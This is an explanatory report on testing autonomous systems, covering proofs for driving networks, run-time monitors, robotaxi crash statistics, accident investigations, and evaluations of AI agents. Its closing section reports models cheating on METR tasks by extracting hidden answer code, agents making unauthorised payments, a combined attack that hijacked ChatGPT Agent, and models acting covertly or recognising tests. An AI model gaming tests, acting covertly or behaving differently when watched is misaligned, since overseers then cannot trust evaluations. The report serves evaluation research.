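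They also needed a limit on how far the steering could drift from its clear-weather value. A car at speed v with wheelbase L and a constant steering error δ moves sideways by about v²T²δ/(2L) in T seconds. The simulated car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane. The researchers set T to 1.85 seconds, based on when cars on the highway began to leave their lane. This gives a limit of about 0.84 degrees, which they applied to the average drift over all the views along the route.

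| Road and training | ReLUs | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear weather only | 5,152 | Proof; stayed in lane | No proof; left lane | No proof; left lane |
| Highway, all conditions | 15,456 | Proof; stayed in lane | Proof; stayed in lane | Proof; stayed in lane |
| Main road, clear weather only | 50,944 | No proof; left lane | No proof; left lane | No proof; left lane |
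| Main road, all conditions | 101,888 | No proof; stayed in lane | No proof; stayed in lane | Proof; stayed in lane |

In all five cases with a proof, the car also stayed in its lane in the simulator. In the two cases where it stayed in its lane without a proof, the program had found combinations that exceeded the limit, but only by varying the strength of the fog or darkness from one view to the next. The simulator applies the same strength along the whole route, so a proof had to cover more conditions than the driving test. On the main road, the proof covered 133 views. Testing just ten strengths at each view would take 10¹³³ combinations, while the calculation took a few minutes.

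These proofs don't show that the car stays in its lane, because the average drift can be within the limit despite a dangerous error. Suppose the steering drifts by ten times the limit for 10 consecutive views out of 133, or about 16 seconds of driving, and is perfect elsewhere. The car would leave the road, but the average drift would be only three quarters of the limit. Ghalan and colleagues first tried judging networks by their worst single view, but this rejected networks that drove well. A moving average over a few seconds might be a better compromise.

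On the main road, the network trained only in clear weather left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog and low sun. Its calculated average drift in those conditions was within the limit, at 69% of it in fog and 37% in low sun. The researchers attribute the failures to the drift at intermediate strengths, which was calculated to exceed the limit. But the car failed at full strength, so the averaged measure probably missed whatever went wrong. Nobody has yet driven the car at intermediate strengths to check the predictions.

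The limit also applies only to how much the steering changes from clear weather. The largest network has a proof for low sun, but on its worst lap it used all the room it had in the lane, partly because it was already well off centre in clear weather.

A blend may also represent fog poorly. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, whereas a half-strength blend fades everything in the same proportion. The researchers had first tried a physical model of fog. Its images matched the simulator's fairly well, but the network steered quite differently on them, so an image that looks right to a person can still be a poor test of a network.

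The networks were also much simpler than current driving software. Guan and colleagues describe systems that combine data from several cameras, laser sensors and maps, predict what other road users will do, and plan a path, and some of these systems also take instructions in ordinary language. Nobody has proved anything comparable about a whole system of this kind, and Guan and colleagues list safety assurance during operation among the field's open problems.

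### A trusted fallback

Run-time assurance avoids the need to prove that the main software is safe. A simpler program monitors the system in operation and takes over before it can break a safety limit. An early form was the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, which does the job well most of the time but is too complex to verify
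- a trusted fallback controller, which does less but is simple enough to verify
- a monitor, which tracks the state of the system
- a switching rule, which determines when the fallback takes over

The switching rule has to act while the fallback can still prevent an accident. Suppose a driverless car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. The car covers 7.5 metres during the delay and 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so the monitor must act when the obstacle is 26.25 metres away. If it checks the distance ten times a second, it needs another 1.5 metres, because the car may pass the critical point just after a check.

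Engineers can prove that this rule works whatever the main software does, even if the software accelerates towards the obstacle until the fallback takes over. But the proof depends on the monitor measuring the distance correctly. If the monitor overestimates distances by 20%, it will measure 26.25 metres when the obstacle is 21.9 metres away. After the delay, the car has 14.4 metres left to brake and hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second, or 26 km/h.

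The same happens if the monitor's model of the world is wrong. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it will hit the obstacle at nearly 9 metres per second even with a perfect distance sensor. The property may also be incomplete. For example, "Do not hit the obstacle ahead" allows the car to stop on a railway crossing. In each case the mathematics is correct but the car is still in danger. A guarantee holds only if the sensing, the model of the world and the stated property are all correct, and engineers have to check these by measurement, testing and judgement.

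### Whether a monitor reduces the evidence needed

The Department of Defense claims in its 2025 guidebook that once a system has a validated run-time assurance monitor, "the strength of evidence required for certification is relaxed", because the monitor will step in when the main software leaves its permitted limits.

In principle, a monitor greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose a regulator will accept one serious crash per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence by road testing alone would take about 300 million miles without a crash. Suppose instead that the main software creates a dangerous situation at most once in 100,000 miles, and the monitor fails in at most one in 1,000 of those situations. Together these rates give the same one crash per 100 million miles. Testing the first rate would take about 300,000 miles without a dangerous situation, and testing the second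 would take about 3,000 dangerous situations without a monitor failure.

However, at a rate of one per 100,000 miles, 3,000 dangerous situations would take 300 million miles of driving to occur naturally. Testers have to stage or simulate them, so the saving depends on how well the artificial situations match the ones the main software will cause. They are most likely to differ when the monitor and the main software share a weakness. If one dangerous situation in 100 involves a pedestrian whom their shared sensors can't detect, the car will crash at least once per 10 million miles, ten times the target rate, however well the monitor handles the other 99. Separate sensors help, though their failures are not fully independent.

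The monitor also has to be simple enough to validate. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, but suggests that machine learning may help it detect anomalies. A learned anomaly detector would need the same kind of evidence as the software it monitors, so the monitor would do much less to reduce the total evidence needed. The department says that defining the limits of safe behaviour and checking them in real time is a "significant challenge", and accepts that the monitor itself adds to the verification work. The department doesn't estimate how much a monitor reduces the evidence needed overall.

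A monitor can also cause crashes by intervening needlessly. An engineer who knows that the distance sensor may read up to 20% too high can make the monitor act at a reading of 31.5 metres instead of 26.25. This prevents the collision in the example, but when the sensor is accurate, the car will sometimes brake hard for an obstacle that the main software was about to avoid. Suppose this happens once every 1,000 miles, and the driver behind hits the car in one of every 1,000 such stops. The monitor then causes one crash per million miles. If it prevents one crash per 100,000 miles, it prevents ten for each one it causes. But if the developer improves the main software until it creates a dangerous situation only once every 10 million miles, the same monitor causes ten crashes for each one it prevents. The crashes it causes may be less severe than those it prevents, but a monitor that makes an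 early version of the car safer can make a later version more dangerous.

Monitors are most useful during testing. The Department of Defense points out that a monitor lets testers try riskier manoeuvres without losing the vehicle, and one monitor can protect many versions of the software. Needless interventions matter less on a closed course, where they mostly waste time. Testers should still count every intervention, because a clean safety record may be due to a monitor that had to intervene every few minutes.

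This approach works only if the fallback can reach a safe state. A car can usually stop, though not safely in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel full of smoke. The underwater vehicle's fallback is to surface, which can bring it up beneath a ship. An aircraft can't stop, so its fallback has to keep flying, avoid other traffic and eventually land, perhaps with a damaged wing or little fuel. A program that can do all this is no longer simple, and it needs much of the evidence that the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

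## Crash rates and accident investigations

Simulations, proofs and monitors all depend on assumptions about real traffic, and the record of cars in service is the most direct check on those assumptions. Driverless taxis have the largest public record of any autonomous system. Crash statistics give average rates over millions of miles, and accident investigators reconstruct individual accidents to find out why they happened.

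### What a small number of crashes can show

If a fleet has 5 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20, the ratio is 0.25, but chance can strongly affect a count as small as 5. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a fleet that averages λ crashes over that distance has exactly k of them with probability e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!. A fleet with a true average of 11.7 would have 5 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true average of 1.6 would have 5 or more 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.08 to 0.58. The fleet is very probably safer than human drivers, but it could have a tenth as many injury crashes or half as many.

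Deaths are much rarer than crashes. A fleet with the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would cover 100 million miles without a death about a third of the time (e^(−1.09) ≈ 0.34), so a record of no deaths over that distance is weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers.

These calculations account only for chance. If the figure of 20 came from more dangerous roads than the fleet uses, the interval would be just as narrow, but the answer would be wrong.

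### Waymo's record

The newest peer-reviewed study of Waymo's crash rate is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by the company's own researchers. They compared Waymo's crashes, taken from reports that operators must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same places. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

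On its website, Waymo applies the same methods to newer data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The published reductions imply that the cars had about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead. Waymo reports that the first study, covering 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers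 and no injury claims. A second study covers 25.3 million miles.

| Who produced the figure | Driverless miles | What they counted | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's researchers | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% fewer (87% to 99%) |
| Waymo's website | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | All injury crashes | 82% fewer (79% to 85%) |
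| Waymo's website | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer (85% to 99%) |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% fewer (60% to 75%) |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Bodily injury claims | 92% fewer |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Those for the website's figures are Poisson intervals on the implied crash counts.)

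Insurance claims are useful because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with recent cars, which have better safety equipment than the average car on the road. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the reductions in that comparison were 86% and 90%, so old cars in the human benchmark explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

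The reductions vary a lot by type of crash. Waymo gives these totals for injury crashes to June 2026.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, and in most of them another vehicle probably hit the Waymo car. In the smaller IIHS sample, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times. Human drivers as a group rear-end others as often as they are rear-ended. One concern is that driverless cars brake abruptly and surprise the driver behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers, but the interval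 runs from 65% less to 3% more, so the real difference could be close to zero.

The IIHS data on deaths match the second Poisson example almost exactly. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, a rate that predicts 1.1 fatal crashes in the 50 million miles Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but a fleet of average human drivers would also have had none a third of the time. The same rate predicts about six for Waymo's total mileage by June 2026. Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category because it says it has too few miles for a significant result. With six expected, however, a count of zero or one would be hard to attribute to chance.

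### Other fleets

Other US companies report their crashes but not their driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate reliable crash rates. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, the driverless taxi company that General Motors owned, and 10 for Zoox. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) roughly estimates that US autonomous vehicles drove a total of 187 million miles in 2025, and that incidents fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. But NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, so part of the fall may be only because companies no longer had to report minor crashes.

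Whether Cruise's cars crashed more or less often than human drivers depends on which collisions are counted. In September 2023, the company publicised a study in which its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over their first million driverless miles. Cruise claimed about 5 million driverless miles by that autumn, and the IIHS team counted 41 crashes worth reporting in driverless operation, which gives a crude rate of roughly 8 per million miles, twice the human rate in the IIHS study. Cruise's comparison included very minor contacts, which human drivers have often and seldom report. Its cars also drove mostly in San Francisco and often at night, so neither figure shows whether they were safer than human drivers.

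In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the mix of crash types in each driverless fleet with the mix for human drivers. This method doesn't require mileage, so he could include every US operator. Crashes while turning across another vehicle's path and crashes involving a single vehicle each made up a smaller share of the total for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the striking car about an eighth as often as the struck one, and this ratio was similar when he left out Waymo. A fleet with a favorable mix of crashes could still crash too often, and Jang makes no claim about crash rates.

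China has several large driverless taxi fleets but no public crash-by-crash register like the American one. Baidu said in 2025 that its cars had averaged about one airbag deployment per 10 million kilometres, or 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's figure for airbag deployments in its own cars is 0.05 per million miles, against 1.06 for human drivers in its US cities. Traffic in Wuhan differs so much from traffic in Phoenix that Baidu's figure means little without a benchmark for human drivers in the same Chinese districts.

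### Matching roads and counting unreported crashes

Critics of Waymo's figures most often object that its cars drive in easier conditions. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' complaints that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo and the IIHS team both left motorways out of the human data for this reason. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Neither could adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. This may make Waymo's record look worse in the comparison, since late-night driving is more dangerous than daytime driving. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27% for human drivers.

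The human crash rate varies greatly with the choice of benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27. The IIHS benchmark covers the wider urban region, whereas Waymo gives extra weight to the busy streets where its taxis work and adds an allowance for unreported crashes. The two also count Waymo's own crashes differently, at 0.67 and 0.31 per million miles. Waymo's method therefore gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes, and the IIHS method gives 76%. Across all cities, the two methods happen to give nearly the same reduction, at 82% and 81%.

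Waymo adjusts the expected number of injury crashes for underreporting, using a NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the expected number would fall from about 1,024 to 696, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%. The national estimate may be wrong for these cities, but no plausible correction would eliminate the reduction. Waymo does not adjust for underreporting in crashes with airbag deployments, which also show an 82% reduction.

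To account for under-reporting, the IIHS team read the description of every crash and judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported it to the police. They discarded 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor, which left 64. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203, so the team's count puts its rate 68% lower. These judgements were subjective, but the researchers would have had to wrongly discard 139 of the 308 crashes, or 45%, for Waymo's rate to equal the human one. The federal files mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes they discarded across all companies. If Waymo's share was the same and every one of those crashes belonged in the count, its rate would still be about 44% below the human one. The conclusion that Waymo crashes less often looks sound, but the 68% figure is much less certain.

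The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than this average does not make a car "safe". The average is the right benchmark for judging whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, but it is too lenient for judging whether the car drives as well as a careful person would.

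### Who keeps the record

Waymo counts its own miles and writes its own crash reports. The IIHS analysis used both, and Waymo quotes IIHS's chief research officer on its website under the heading of research partners. Still, Waymo would have had to report three times its real mileage to fake the IIHS result. It publishes the data behind its figures, including an identifier for each crash, so others can check them against the federal files.

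The wording of the reports is a subtler problem. Jang used a language model to infer from the operators' descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only 7. Jang attributes this to how the operators describe the crashes. The descriptions also omit police involvement. In 46% of the crashes for which the federal form named a police agency, the text never mentioned the police and the model classified the crash as too minor to report.

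Empty cars also make driverless cars look safer in the injury figures, because there are fewer people to hurt. About half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample involved an empty car. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that the reduction in airbag deployments is about as large as the reduction in injuries. This supports the overall result but doesn't correct the exact injury figure.

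### Remote helpers and changing software

When a Waymo car's software is uncertain about what its sensors detect, it can request help from a person in a remote centre. Waymo says an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. The crash rate therefore reflects the performance of the cars and their remote helpers together. This combined rate is what matters to passengers and pedestrians, but it might change if the company doubled its fleet without adding helpers.

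The totals also combine many versions of the software, so a good average over six years could hide a bad recent release. Waymo answers that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the data makes each part less conclusive. The second argument was stronger when the fleet was small. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, a release in use for six weeks would cover about 23 million miles and have about 16 injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate. A release twice as dangerous would have about 31, which would be hard to mistake for chance, so Waymo could now publish injury crashes by release. It would expect only about 0.3 serious-injury crashes per release, far too few to notice a doubling.

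### Why disengagements are a poor measure

Before companies had enough driverless miles to compare crash rates, journalists often ranked them by disengagements, the occasions when a test driver takes over or the software hands back control. California published yearly counts for each company testing there. A company with one disengagement per 10,000 miles looked ten times as good as a company with one per 1,000 miles.

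The number of disengagements depends on the routes and the drivers as much as on the software. A company can lower it by testing on quiet suburban roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene. Companies have also disagreed about which takeovers to report, and some used simulations afterwards to decide whether a takeover had been necessary. A cautious driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble makes the test safer but the software look worse, while a driver who isn't watching produces no disengagements. The measure can't be used for cars that operate without a driver, which are the ones that most need evaluating.

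### Tempe, 2018

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
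|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors detect Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software changes its mind several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a bicycle is in the car's path, and holds back for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alarm and starts to slow down |
| 0 | The car hits her at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking for false alarms. They had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

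The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. The car was about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 mph, and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 28 metres. Even if the same braking had begun only 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have reduced the collision speed to about 17 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. Uber had recently gone from two people in each car to one, and it disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on, and the car avoided the collision in 17.

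A closed-track test using a dummy with a bicycle, away from any crossing, would very likely have exposed the fault in an afternoon. Tests derived from the requirements would have missed it, because the requirements did not cover pedestrians outside crossings. Uber could also have discovered the danger of an inattentive operator without a special test, by reviewing footage from the camera that filmed her inside the car on ordinary drives.

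### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked too late, hit her at about 19 mph and stopped on top of her. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car was designed to pull over after a minor collision to get out of traffic. Engineers from Exponent, a consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of the woman. Her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout. A human driver would have known that someone was under the car and would not have moved it.

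Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and changed it so that they would stay stopped after a collision like this. It estimated in the recall that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so road testing was unlikely to find the problem first. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a pen-and-paper method for finding unsafe commands, might well have found it, because pulling over is dangerous when someone is beneath the car. Engineers could then have tested the pull-over maneuver with a dummy under a stationary car, or fed the collision detector a wrong reading in simulation to see what the car did.

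Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service. For anyone who relies on operators' descriptions of crashes, this example is more worrying than any of Jang's because the report omitted the most important fact.

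### School buses, 2025 and 2026

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round a bus that was letting children off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The agency noted that Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, and thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

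In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped school buses, recorded by cameras on the buses. In one case, the student was still in the road (WBHM, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*). Waymo wrote to the district about its software updates on 5 November, and the district's lawyer counted five more violations after that letter (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at the times when children were travelling, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district told CBS News that Waymo had refused.

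Waymo said it had finished updating its cars by 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The violations continued, and by late January *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta.

The NTSB opened its own investigation, and its preliminary findings cover one case in Austin. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, then sent a remote helper in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop. So at least one violation after the update came from a person's mistake, together with a design that let the car proceed on one wrong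 answer.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall has worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. A query is not a finding of fault, and the total number of incidents is not public.

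The majority of the incidents followed the update, so it did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have helped. The recalled software had been on the road since 20 August 2025, and at 2 million miles a week the fleet would have driven about 25 million miles before the update was complete. It drove 100 million in the first half of 2026 alone. If encounters with buses rose in proportion, more incidents would have followed the update than preceded it even if the update had cut the rate of incidents per encounter to a third. To judge whether the update worked, NHTSA needs the number of encounters as well as the number of violations.

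Waymo has said that a software issue contributed to the school bus violations, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covers software from the 20 August release until the one before 5 November. This suggests that an update introduced the fault. If so, Waymo could have found it before release by comparing how the old and new versions handled stored encounters with buses. However, Atlanta's count of violations begins in May, so an earlier version may have had the same weakness.

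Waymo could also have cheaply tested its vehicles with a real bus on a closed course, using different lights, in different weather and from every direction of approach. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reported that Waymo met the Austin district in December, after the recall, to discuss collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Testing for the remote helper's mistake would require a different method, in which helpers see recorded scenes with buses and the company counts their wrong answers.

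### A low average and a repeated error

None of the school bus violations caused a collision, so they do not appear in Waymo's crash rate. If a car had seriously injured a child, Waymo's count of serious crashes to June 2026 would have risen from about 3 to 4, and the reduction would have fallen only from 95% to 93%.

After the IIHS results came out, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, argued that people should judge driverless cars by data over millions of miles and not by "a single viral video" (Smart Cities Dive). He is right that one bad case is weak evidence about average performance. But the Austin district had recordings of the cars making the same mistake about two dozen times, and it wanted that mistake fixed regardless of the average.

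In *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*, Waymo's safety chief told CBS News that the company was confident its cars did better than human drivers around school buses, and that people in Austin had illegally passed the buses more than 10,000 times a year. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the comparison needs a rate per encounter. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 3,000, the 32 Waymo violations known by late January would be about one in 2,000 encounters over five months, though cameras will have missed some violations. This could well be better than the human rate.

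Human and Waymo violations still call for different responses. Human violations come from thousands of people with different reasons, and nobody can correct them all at once. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so one good update can remove a fault from the whole fleet. A low average violation rate is a poor reason to leave a known fault in place when it is that easy to fix. It is a better reason to keep the fleet on the road while engineers work on the fix, provided the cars can avoid the dangerous situation in the meantime. The district's request to keep them away during school runs would have done roughly that.

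The two kinds of evidence also imply different standards for good driving. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a stopped vehicle, causing minor injuries. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, and Waymo said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. That is an advantage in emergency braking. But the model driver also starts at 17 mph, so the comparison doesn't test whether that was too fast outside her school, with children and a crossing guard nearby. With the same braking, a car going just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching her.

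## Tests of software agents built on general-purpose models

Waymo's crash rate is informative because its cars do one job on mapped roads and a crash is easy to recognise, but testers of software agents have neither advantage. Developers build these agents by connecting a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The same agent might repair a program and then fill in a tax form.

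### No fixed domain and no fixed system

An agent with internet access has nothing like a self-driving taxi's operational design domain. Users can ask it to do almost anything, and it chooses its own steps through websites and programs that change without notice. Nobody knows how common each task will be, so testers cannot draw a representative sample.

The system being tested also changes quickly. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and by the start of December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had results for GPT-6.2 Astra. A new language model can change an agent's behaviour on every task, so little of the evidence about the old model applies to the new one.

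An agent's test results depend on its operating rules and computing budget as well as its model. OpenAI tested agents in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of these tests. When the agent also had rules about when to ask the user for approval, the figure fell to 8.0%. OpenAI made the tests deliberately difficult, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, but testing the model without the rules would have more than doubled the apparent risk. AISI found that raising an agent's computing limit changes how difficult a task it can solve.

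Testing the parts separately can also make an agent look safer than it is. In July 2025, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web. They first thought the product's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

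### Three scores for one model

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. To estimate the horizon, METR gives the agent software tasks of many lengths and finds the length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model's result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

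| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

The scores differ so much because testers count cheating differently. Suppose an agent tries ten long tasks, solves three by permitted means, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the testers discard the five cheated attempts, the rate is 60%, or three out of five. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the agent's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

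All three rules have defects, and all of them count undetected cheating as success. Counting detected cheating as failure can understate an agent's ability, because the agent might have solved the task properly with more effort. Counting it as success mixes skill at the task with skill at beating the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which were already scarce. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite were designed to take 16 hours or more. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the interval excludes very little.

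How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. Evaluators should count it as failure if they want to know whether they can hand work to the agent, because a program that only appears to work is useless. But if they are testing what damage the agent could do, they should take cheating seriously as evidence of ability.

METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, relying on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This judgement is reasonable, but it is based mostly on evidence from outside the test. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

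Other testers have the same problem. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of what models can do in cyberattacks.

### Agents that recognise a test

Language models, like some earlier machines, may behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a language model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Testers call this evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by reading the reasoning the model writes before it acts (its chain of thought) and counting the mentions of a test.

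Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, examines covert actions, in which a model secretly does something its developers would not want. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against such behaviour before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But mentions of being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. In a separate experimental run that trained for ability and included no safety training, awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

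The researchers then edited the models' reasoning to add or remove remarks such as "This might be an alignment test," and this changed how often the models acted covertly. The improvement may therefore have been partly a response to being tested, as OpenAI warned.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let a be the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and r₂ its rate in the others:

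measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If recognition is equally likely in every run, the error is modest, with a measured rate of 9.8% at 2% awareness and 7.9% at 20.6% awareness. But recognition may be most likely in the tests that offer a temptation, because an unguarded password looks like a trap. If the agent recognises every test in which it would otherwise misbehave, and these are 10% of all tests, the measured rate could be zero at the same 20.6% awareness. The overall awareness rate therefore does not show how large the error is. It also excludes any recognition that the model does not write down.

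Awareness of being tested was much higher by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's system card reports that Apollo had three days to test a near-final version for deception and sabotage. The model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction, given this level of awareness and the short testing time.

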